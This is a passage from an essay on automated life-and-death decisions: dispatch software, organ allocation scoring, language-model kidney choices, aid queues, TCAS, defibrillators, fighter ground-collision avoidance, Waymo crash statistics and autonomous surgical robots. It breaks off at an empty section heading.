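The program's figure in the last row is low mostly because cardiac arrests are rare. Only 1,110 of the calls concerned one, and the program caught about 943 of these. But it also flagged 2.6% of the roughly 168,000 other calls, producing about 4,370 false alarms. Dispatchers who find that four in five alerts are false have some reason to ignore them. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the program did not explain its predictions, so dispatchers had little help in telling true alerts from false ones.

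Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each extra arrest. This may well be justified, since a patient in cardiac arrest has only minutes, but it depends on who else was waiting for those ambulances. Somebody has to settle the question by choosing the threshold for an alert, much as Yu and colleagues had to decide how many needless reviews to accept to catch a warm river day.

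A Swedish trial tested software for a decision even closer to the common view of dispatch. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 occasions when two or more patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. Nurses had already judged all these patients low priority. In a random half of cases, the dispatcher saw which patient the program rated most at risk. The researchers checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the sickest patient, judged by a standard score based on the vital signs crews measured on arrival.

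It had done so in 68.3% of cases with the program's help and 62.5% without. Choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%, so experienced staff were not much better than chance. The task is hard to do by telephone. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the program's choice 80.9% of the time, and Spangler and colleagues estimated that always doing so would have raised the result to 72.2%. The improvement from 62.5% to 68.3% barely reached statistical significance, and they warned that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data could affect whether it did.

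*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found only these two randomised trials among 18 studies and saw no consistent improvement in them. It rated the Swedish trial as having a high risk of bias. Both trials used older kinds of program, so they are better evidence of how dispatchers respond to advice than of what current AI could do with a call. Neither trial shows that a machine should rank emergency calls alone, but the Swedish figures also make it hard to argue that patients are safe as long as a person does the ranking.

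### Livers and kidneys

A waiting list for organs is structured like a queue for ambulances, except that the wait can last months. The 2024/25 edition of NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation Report* counted 781 patients on the UK liver list. Since March 2018, the UK has offered livers from donors who died of brain death to patients on a national list ranked by a computer program. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the aim as giving each liver to the patient likely to benefit from it most.

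The UK compared three possible aims for allocating livers in a simulation, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. Ranking patients by need favours those who will die soonest without a transplant, ranking by utility favours those who will do best after one, and ranking by benefit favours those who would gain the most years of life from one. Ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life overall. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score predicts this benefit from 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Most countries, such as Australia, have traditionally relied on urgency instead, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

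The dispute is about how many years of survival the score should count. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), a submission by patient groups, explains that the score counts only the first five years after a transplant because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. Suppose a 62-year-old would live one year without a transplant and at least five with one, while a 30-year-old would live three years without one and 40 with one. The younger patient would gain 37 years over a lifetime but only two within the five-year limit. The older patient would gain four within that limit and so comes first. PSC Support wants the scheme to consider giving more weight to years beyond the limit.

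Putting the older patient first may be defensible, since the younger one has three years in which another liver may become available. After the change, deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term and evened out across age groups, but livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older ones. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, which relies on a BBC report, gives an average wait of 172 days for patients aged 26 to 39 before the change, about 40 days longer than for those over 60. It puts the present gap at 156 days in one place and over 200 in another. By either figure, younger patients now wait much longer than older ones, and improving the program's calculations would not settle whether that is fair.

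A general-purpose language model also favors some patients over others when someone asks it to choose between them, although nobody may have chosen those priorities deliberately. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares several language models' answers to such choices with those of people in earlier experiments. In one test, eight imaginary patients differed in age, drinking and general health, and respondents chose who should get the only kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs. The 289 human respondents generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, but many of the models did the reverse. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the patients' health or drinking habits, while people were more willing to trade one consideration against another.

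The models were also more certain than people. In a set of 14 choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. When Dickerson and colleagues let respondents toss a coin instead of choosing, people did so across all kinds of cases, but the models rarely did. Training four open-source models on 3,960 human decisions raised their accuracy in predicting people's choices from 54–58% to 69–77%. It also taught them to toss coins, but usually in cases where the person had made a choice.

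The cases were simplified, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may weigh patients differently. A model that disagrees with most survey respondents is not necessarily wrong. The liver score never chooses at random, so certainty is not unique to language models. But PSC Support knew about the five-year limit and could ask for a change, whereas Dickerson and colleagues had to put the same choices to each model dozens of times to work out what it was prioritising.

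### A queue that rejects no one

Humanitarian agencies have to choose among far more people. Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet* that the 2026 global appeal counted 239 million people in need, but its most restricted version would reach only 87 million. Nowak thinks priorities cannot be set manually on that scale, and proposes that software may build a queue for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own". This rule is one laboratory's design principle, not a law, and nobody has yet trained the laboratory's model on real data.

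Requiring a person to make every rejection seems right, because wrongly accepting a family costs some money, while wrongly rejecting one may leave it hungry. But when there isn't enough money for everyone, a queue can reject people without anyone deciding to. Suppose an agency can help 300 of 1,000 households and its staff have time to read 400 files. The program rejects nobody, but 600 households get nothing and nobody reads their files.

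Those households may include many that the agency most wants to help. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households and missed 53% of those eligible. Choosing by area would have missed 55% to 67%. A more accurate method, which would have missed about 37%, needed a national register that Togo did not have. The errors are large with or without machine learning. Staff who started at the top of the queue would mostly see households that the program had ranked well. Nowak's rule would protect people better if it also required staff to read some files at random from the bottom, which would reveal households the program had missed.

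### Setting priorities and applying them

In all these cases, setting priorities is separate from applying them. The parcel company sets a priority when it puts a £5 penalty on a late delivery, and the program applies it when it plans a route. For organs, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* describes a working group of clinicians, scientists, statisticians, managers and patient or lay representatives. The group compares simulated versions of a scheme and discusses their shortcomings, and the simulations help determine how much weight each factor should get. The program then ranks the patients. Whoever chose five years for the liver score probably affected more lives than any single offer of a liver will. Moor wanted people to decide which values take priority, so he could let the program do the ranking but would want people to choose the number of years.

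Applying an agreed priority can still be a life-and-death decision. Nobody in London disputed that crews should reach patients quickly, and the failure was entirely in how the service pursued that aim. Applying a priority can also involve setting new ones, as Johnson argued against Moor. The Swedish program had to combine four predicted outcomes into one score. Spangler and colleagues gave an abnormal condition when the ambulance arrived four times the weight of admission to hospital or death within 30 days. They reasonably chose these weights to match the standard score for vital signs, but different weights could have sent some ambulances to different patients.

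Defenders of automated dispatch can reply that written priorities are easier to challenge than a dispatcher's discretion. Before London automated dispatch, crews or their stations could decide which ambulance to send, and a patient's family would have struggled to learn why one crew went and another stayed. Reeves could identify the exact rule that kept a reported heart attack out of Category 1. People can also test a written rule on past cases before using it, and any correction applies to every later caller. In January 2025, NHS Pathways changed its rules so that handlers presume a cardiac arrest when anyone collapses unconscious during sport, even if the person seems to be breathing regularly.

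This is a strong reply, but such challenges mostly help later patients. The new rule on sport came 13 months after the Resuscitation Council UK guidance it followed, and in August 2026 the company behind MPDS was still reviewing its own advice. Robinson had less than three hours to live and nobody to appeal to. A dispatcher with more discretion might have taken his fear of a heart attack seriously or dismissed it. An ambulance service could get some of the benefits of both rules and discretion by letting handlers use their own judgment to raise a call's category but never to lower it, though this would send more crews to false alarms.

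The reply also works only if people outside the organisation can read the priorities. The program in Copenhagen had no written priorities for a dispatcher or a patient to challenge. Nowak's model is easier to read, because anyone running it can see the weight it gives each of seven criteria. But Nowak will not publish the criteria's names until August 2030, so that participants in the laboratory's survey do not learn how it scores their answers. If an agency used the model before then, a family that received no aid could learn its place in the queue but not what the ranking was based on.

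## Life-and-death actions already left to machines because people are too slow

Miles Robinson died almost three hours after his granddaughter rang 999, so somebody had time to review his ranking. Other emergencies last less than a minute, and machines already make some of the decisions in them. Anyone who wants every life-and-death decision to stay with humans has to explain what should happen to those machines.

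### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses their transponders' automatic replies to track each aircraft's distance, direction and height. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the aircraft are closest. Two airliners ten miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute will be closest in 40 seconds.

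When that time runs short, TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so on the ten-level scale TCAS only recommends an action (level 4). In 2002 the rules did not make clear whether pilots could follow a controller's instruction instead of the resolution advisory.

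Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev taking 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minute before they collided in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
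|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tell the controller they are descending |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |

The Tupolev's crew were starting their descent when TCAS called for a climb. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed this out, and the captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their TCAS had instructed. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board the two planes died.

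The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. Instead, the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller had told only the Tupolev to descend. It had dropped about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended.

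Two crews on a collision course can't agree within half a minute whether to follow the controller or TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, so a rule has to settle it beforehand. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, found that the rules and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. TCAS now has priority over the controller. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot's website, American crews already followed this rule, and the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees with it. Pilots can still refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, but under guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

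There are good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller. It is in both cockpits and coordinates its instructions, while a controller may be busy with other traffic and learns what a crew is doing only when the crew reports it. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart. He was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights.

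The rule will sometimes be wrong. Safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. People are still improving TCAS. After Überlingen and a 2001 near-collision over Japan, in which pilots had also flown against TCAS instructions, engineers changed the program so that it could reverse an instruction in more cases where two aircraft are climbing or descending together.

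### Defibrillators

A cardiac arrest often begins with ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers instead of pumping. An electric shock can stop the quivering and let a normal rhythm return, but without resuscitation the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with each minute of delay. A patient who waits for a doctor will usually die, so many stations and offices keep an automated external defibrillator on the wall.

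A bystander sticks a defibrillator's two pads to the patient's chest, and the pads pick up the heart's electrical signal. Over several seconds, the program measures features such as the speed, size and regularity of the waves and classifies the rhythm by whether a shock might correct it. It advises no shock for a flat line, because a shock would not help, or for a normal rhythm, because a shock could do harm. If it advises a shock, most models prompt the bystander to press a button, while fully automatic ones give a warning and deliver the shock themselves. An implanted defibrillator classifies the rhythm and delivers the shock with nobody else involved.

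In Baum and Laux's terms, the bystander with the button is in the loop, because no shock is given until she presses it. But she can't read the heart's rhythm, and she can't shock a patient whose rhythm the program has rejected. She can only check that nobody is touching the patient, or refuse to press. Her approval makes the shock safer for the people nearby but adds no medical judgment.

People made the medical judgment when they set the standard for the defibrillator's program. Under the American Heart Association's performance goals, the program should recognise more than 90% of recordings of fibrillation and withhold the shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. Either error can kill the patient, and the goals reflect a decision about how to balance the two risks.

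### Fighter aircraft that pull themselves up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up, or fixate on something else. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes the controls, rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and returns control. The pilot can override it.

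Shapiro describes a student who passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while his instructor called on the radio for him to recover. He was less than four seconds from death when the automatic system pulled the aircraft up. Lockheed Martin says he regained consciousness during the climb and pulled harder himself.

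The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots have to fly low and in close formation, and it would be dangerous if the system kept taking control. The designers therefore accepted that it would fail to prevent some crashes. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

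Evidence played a large part in the adoption of the automatic ground collision avoidance system for fighter aircraft. Engineers had a working version in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a misleading analysis of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out the aircraft's flight hours. When he included them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots were incapacitated or could not react in time, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. By 2010 testers had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

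Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014, while the Air Force laboratory's page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The company's head in Israel gave the higher count as a minimum when she announced that Israel was buying the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). These numbers are small, but they are unusually good evidence compared with, for example, investigations of ambulance delays, which can seldom establish so clearly what would have happened otherwise. Few people would doubt that an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would have died without the system.

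### Driverless cars

A driverless taxi does all the driving, so it makes many more decisions than these systems, and the evidence about it is statistical. Waymo, the largest operator, reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares their crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance.

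| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | about 93 | about 7 | −93% |

The expected numbers come from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where those cars drive most. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, so 68 recorded crashes would count as 100. It doesn't correct for unreported serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. Both the Waymo and human figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

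Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but it uses federally required crash reports, publishes the data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) did its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It finds that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the police-reportable crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The 68% depends partly on the researchers' judgments about which crashes a reasonable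 person would have reported.

The two comparisons agree closely on injuries, so Waymo's advantage is unlikely to come from its choice of method. However, they cover only the five areas where Waymo drives, none of which gets much snow. People also crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage figures are yearly averages. The average human driver includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so the comparisons don't suit a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend with a new car. One study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with recent car models, and found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo. There are no public data on how far sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way.

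Fatal crashes are too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers yet. If human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 300 million miles without one before it could be 95% confident that they had a lower rate. Waymo has driven less than that and says it has too few miles to report deaths separately. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, none of which appeared to be its fault. The record on serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but it would not reveal a fault that seldom injures anyone but kills when it does.

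The results also provide little evidence about other companies. Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS could not calculate a rate for any of the others. The results don't guarantee how the next version of Waymo's software will drive, since they combine all the versions used so far. The IIHS concluded that the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

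When a driverless car kills someone, there is no driver to blame. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning, the company is responsible for the car and the regulator for the standard it had to meet. Police can fine or arrest a careless driver, but the Los Angeles Times notes that driverless cars in California have broken traffic rules without penalty, although this is about to change. The company can pay compensation but can't go to prison, so this division of responsibility won't satisfy people who think a road death sometimes calls for punishment.

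### The argument from speed

In the formula for choosing between a person and a machine, the "value of a human decision" could outweigh a machine's accuracy only if a person is able to decide. An unconscious pilot cannot decide, so reserving the decision for him would in practice mean that nobody pulled the aircraft up. This argument from speed applies wherever people cannot decide in time and doing nothing is worse than relying on the machine.

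Speed alone is a weak argument for driverless taxis. A Waymo drives for hours in which nothing urgent happens, and a human could do most of that driving. If speed were the only reason to use a machine, the obvious solution would be a human driver with automatic emergency braking. Waymo estimates that such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent roughly one crash in eight. Waymo reports a much larger reduction for its own cars, 82% of injury crashes. The case for the taxi therefore depends on its whole record, as did Moor's case for the cars he imagined, which passengers could not override.

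People can also create the urgency themselves. Cardiac arrest is urgent by nature, but an army that buys faster weapons leaves its enemy less time to decide, and has less time itself once the enemy does the same. In such cases, the slowness of people justifies using a machine only if there was a good reason to create the urgency.

Besides acting quickly, TCAS, the defibrillator and the fighter's system each have one narrow aim that almost nobody disputes. People tested them for years before relying on them and built in limits such as the pilot's override. They also decided the policy beforehand, including which heart rhythms justify a shock and how low a pilot may fly before the system takes over. Driverless cars fit this pattern less well. Everyone wants fewer crashes, but a car also has to get its passenger somewhere in reasonable time, and the room it leaves a cyclist determines how risk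 and inconvenience are divided between cyclist and passenger. The people exposed to that risk may have had no say in the policy. In California, a state commission decides where robotaxis may operate, and a San Diego council member told the Los Angeles Times that the city "didn't even know when the robotaxis were coming".

### Whether the principle can allow for these machines

Someone who believes that certain decisions belong to humans can still accept these machines, and the best argument for doing so is that the machines don't make decisions of that kind. The principle forbids a machine to judge a person, for instance by deciding that he deserves prison or that his life is worth less than another's. A defibrillator makes no such judgment. It treats everyone with the same heart rhythm the same way, for a purpose nearly all of them would endorse. People decided that patients with certain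 rhythms should get a shock, and the machine detects those rhythms. UNESCO's passage on ceding control in limited contexts leaves room for this reading.

Distinguishing between rescuing people and judging them is better than making a general exception for emergencies. That exception would let a machine make any decision when time was short, including whom to shoot, which the distinction would still forbid. The distinction also explains why an unconscious pilot loses no dignity when his aircraft saves him.

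Anyone who relies on this distinction has to give up the common view's test, because a decision can now be a matter of life and death and still be fit for a machine. Much of medicine will also qualify as fit for a machine, including the risk estimate and the incision in the 79-year-old's case. He has weeks to decide, so speed is no reason to use a machine for either, but the principle would no longer be a reason to refuse one.

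Anyone who defends human control by saying that people chose the machine's policy in advance must also explain why that is enough for a defibrillator but not for a court. A legislature that let a program apply its sentencing rules could also truthfully say that people had made the decision. The defender can reply that people disagree about what a sentence is for, while nobody disputes that a fibrillating heart should beat normally again. That is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it relies on the rival view that the features of a decision, in this case how clear its standard is, should settle who makes it.

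Even when everyone agrees on the aim, an automated system can save some people and kill others. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on aircraft, prevents far more collisions than it causes, but those it causes may kill people who would otherwise have landed safely. Nobody chooses these victims or knows beforehand who they will be. Anyone who accepts TCAS on those terms accepts that a better overall record can justify some deaths caused by a machine, and so can no longer reject a surgical program merely because it will sometimes kill a patient whom a surgeon would have saved.

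## Surgery and medical treatment

Repairing the 79-year-old's artery would take at least five decisions: whether to operate, how to plan the repair (including which stretch of artery to replace), how to make each cut and stitch, how to respond to surprises such as heavy bleeding, and when to stop. Machines already do some of the cutting, although surgery is commonly treated as a single decision.

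Stopping an operation can mean judging that the work is done, or giving up because continuing has become too dangerous. Giving up reopens the question of whether to operate. The patient is unconscious by then, so someone else has to decide based on whatever he said beforehand.

### How much surgical robots do by themselves

The best-known surgical robot, the da Vinci, moves only when a surgeon controls it from a console. Other robots do more on their own. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) sorted surgical robots on a five-level scale, separate from the ten-level scale for automation in general. They screened almost 38,000 records and found 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared between 2015 and 2023, including some older ones with new features.

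| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Works under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the particular patient and carries it out if the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
| 4. High autonomy | Operates with very little supervision | 0 |
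| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

The levels measure how much a robot does, not how much harm it could do. Of the three Level 3 robots, one mills bone for hip and knee replacements, one takes prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The hair robot therefore ranks two levels above the da Vinci, which surgeons use to remove tumours. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

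Specialists also disagree about which level particular robots belong at. Lee and colleagues place AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, at Level 2, but *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of Level 3. A claim that a robot has reached a certain level therefore means little without an explanation of what the surgeon still does.

### Cutting that machines already do

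For years, machines have cut, burned or irradiated patients' tissue after a surgeon has set the plan. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) argue that medicine has already accepted autonomous devices without calling them autonomous. They describe the first three procedures below, and Khanna and colleagues describe the fourth.

| Procedure | What the surgeon does first | What the machine then does |
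|---|---|---|
| Laser eye surgery | Sets the parameters and fixes the eye to the laser | Cuts a flap and reshapes the cornea |
| Hip or knee replacement | Approves a plan and matches it to the patient's bone | Mills the cavity for the implant |
| Radiosurgery in the brain | Plans the target and the dose | Delivers the radiation |
| Prostate surgery with AquaBeam | Marks the contours, angle and depth | Removes the tissue inside them |

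In all four, a person decides whether to operate and what the result should be, then watches the machine work. Gumbs and colleagues rate the first two at Level 4 on their own scale, but Lee and colleagues put the bone-milling robot at Level 3. None of these machines needs to learn, because each follows a programmed sequence.

Such procedures suit a machine partly because the tissue stays in its planned position. A thigh bone keeps its shape when the patient breathes, and the surgeon fixes the eye in place. Soft organs such as the bowel move and stretch, so the first cut can make the plan out of date. Whoever cuts them has to keep revising the plan, which makes it much harder to automate the cutting alone.

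### The SRT-H experiment

Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. During the operation, they clip and cut two small tubes. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to do this step with a da Vinci robot and no surgeon at the controls.

The program learned by imitating people who did the job by controlling the robot, using more than 30 gallbladders taken from pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports about 17 hours of recordings. The team's project page, also titled *SRT-H* (2025), lists about 18,000 demonstrations, so they lasted a few seconds each on average. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misplaced the grippers and then showed how to recover.

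The program has two layers. Every three seconds, the upper layer takes the latest five camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as "grab gallbladder". It also produces a possible correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and a signal for whether the robot needs correcting. If it does, the lower layer receives the correction; otherwise it receives the instruction. The lower layer combines those words with the camera images to produce about two seconds of movement. Because the two layers communicate in words, a surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it.

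Corrections matter because small risks add up over the task's 17 steps. If a robot that could not recover from mistakes had a 95% chance of getting each step right, it would complete all 17 about 42% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it would fail about one time in six. In one of the team's videos, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once, and the upper layer corrects it to clip only one.

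Kim and colleagues tested the program on eight previously unseen gallbladders, and it completed every step of the clipping and cutting on all eight without a surgeon taking over. People still loaded new clips and changed the tools, as a nurse would. The upper layer chose the right correction only about 70% of the time, but it could try again three seconds later.

In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved less than an expert surgeon, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer. The researchers altered the instruments to make the motions of clipping and cutting without actually doing either, so the surgeon and the robot could work on the same gallbladders.

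Eight successes out of eight are impressive, but a program that failed three times in ten would still have about a 6% chance of such a run. The gallbladders also had no blood flow and were not inside a breathing animal. The experiment left out the rest of the operation, such as freeing the gallbladder from the liver, and could not test how a patient would recover. Kim and colleagues accurately describe the result as "step-level autonomy". It shows that a machine can learn a delicate series of cuts on soft tissue when the standard is clear and there is no bleeding.

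### Live animals and people

Research on live animals has moved quickly. Before SRT-H, a robot called STAR had stitched the bowels of live pigs, with a surgeon choosing among its plans. In August 2025, the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that its program had held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. These were separate tasks, not a whole operation. According to Quast's *No Hands on Deck*, an overview from a patent firm, the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot reported in December 2025 that its Toumai robot had removed a live pig's gallbladder, completing 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction.

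In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a robot remove the appendix from live rabbits. They clipped sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four animals. The surgeon rehearsed the cut without electric current and severed the appendix only in a final demonstration on each animal, so the program learned from at most four real cuts.

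Two robot arms then operated on four other rabbits. In three of them, the program took 15 to 34 seconds to grip the appendix, lift it and cut through it with an electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one arm during the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation, and the researchers found no gross abnormality.

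The program could make the cut, but the surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation, and could take over at any moment. Yee and colleagues had built software to identify the phase automatically, but with the camera they used on the live rabbits, its results matched the surgeon's judgment only 24.6% of the time, so a person still had to tell the program when to cut.

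Their earlier tests in a simulator also show how hard it is to choose a safe program. They measured how far each version's movements differed from the surgeon's recorded movements. Across one series of five versions, this difference shrank from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the point of entry into the body rose from 6% to 69%. The percentages are rough because each version had only 16 runs, but the rise is too large to be chance. In this series, the version that copied the surgeon most closely was the most dangerous, so a hospital that judged surgical programs by how well they imitate good surgeons could buy the wrong one.

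Some widely read reports of autonomous surgery are wrong. In July 2026, UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* announced that surgeons had removed gallbladders from live animals using humanoid robots whose movements they controlled throughout. They used one robot with a human assistant, and then two robots side by side. But El Tabloide's *Por primera vez, robots humanoides realizan una cirugía en un cerdo vivo* reported that the two robots had operated autonomously. The New York Sun ran the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* directly above an explanation that surgeons had controlled the robots.

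Surgical robots have done less in people. In October 2025, the eye surgeon Uday Devgan performed ten robotic cataract operations, the first in humans according to Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*. Devgan fully controlled the robot in five operations, partly controlled and partly supervised it in the other five, and reported no complications. Apart from programmed procedures such as laser eye surgery, autonomous surgery "remains largely confined to academic research", according to *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, a September 2026 paper on removing kidney tumours.

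### The case for keeping the surgeon

The strongest practical reason to keep human surgeons is that operations go wrong in ways nobody planned for. Khanna and colleagues point out that even routine operations bring unexpected findings, unusual anatomy and scars from earlier surgery. They argue that surgeons rely on tacit knowledge, meaning skills they cannot put into words, and that AI may never be able to replicate it.

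The argument from tacit knowledge is weaker than it was, because SRT-H acquired some of a surgeon's skill by copying what people did, without anyone having to put that skill into words. But a program that learns by copying can learn only from what happens in its recordings. Recordings of four rabbits contain few emergencies, and recordings from dead tissue may be little help. When Yee and colleagues trained their program on dead rabbits first, this made no difference to whether it passed their final checks for use on live ones. A surgeon can also meet an emergency for the first time, but can fall back on general knowledge of the body.

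A surgeon who only supervises may also have to take over in an emergency. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026), a review of how teams share control in robotic surgery, compares calm stitching with sudden heavy bleeding. During stitching, one surgeon at a console can sensibly control the camera and several instruments. When blood hides the view, the same arrangement can delay the rescue, and the safest course may be to pass control to the bedside assistant, switch to another kind of operation or abandon the manoeuvre. The review recommends that teams agree beforehand who may start, veto, hand over and recover each function. A supervisor also needs to be able to finish the operation by hand, and that skill is harder to keep up for someone who seldom operates.

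Khanna and colleagues say that, to consent, patients need accurate information about what a system can do, its risks and how far a person will be involved. This is difficult to provide when "robotic surgery" can mean either a surgeon moving every instrument or a machine milling bone to a plan, and when newspapers confuse the two. Patients can consent to a machine doing the cutting, as they already do in laser eye surgery, but consent still requires someone to explain the choice and to ask the 79-year-old, while he is awake, what he would want if the operation went badly.

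It is easiest to hold someone responsible for an operation when a surgeon approves each plan. Lee and colleagues note that with the Level 2 and 3 robots now in use, the surgeon is responsible as the final decision-maker. That is fair if the surgeon can understand the plan and stop the machine in time. It would be much less fair at Level 4, where a surgeon might be blamed for a cut that nobody could have prevented. Simpson and Müller would hold the hospital and manufacturer to a standard that people can check across many operations. Gumbs and colleagues similarly want surgeons, institutions and manufacturers to share responsibility.

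### The case for needing the surgeon less

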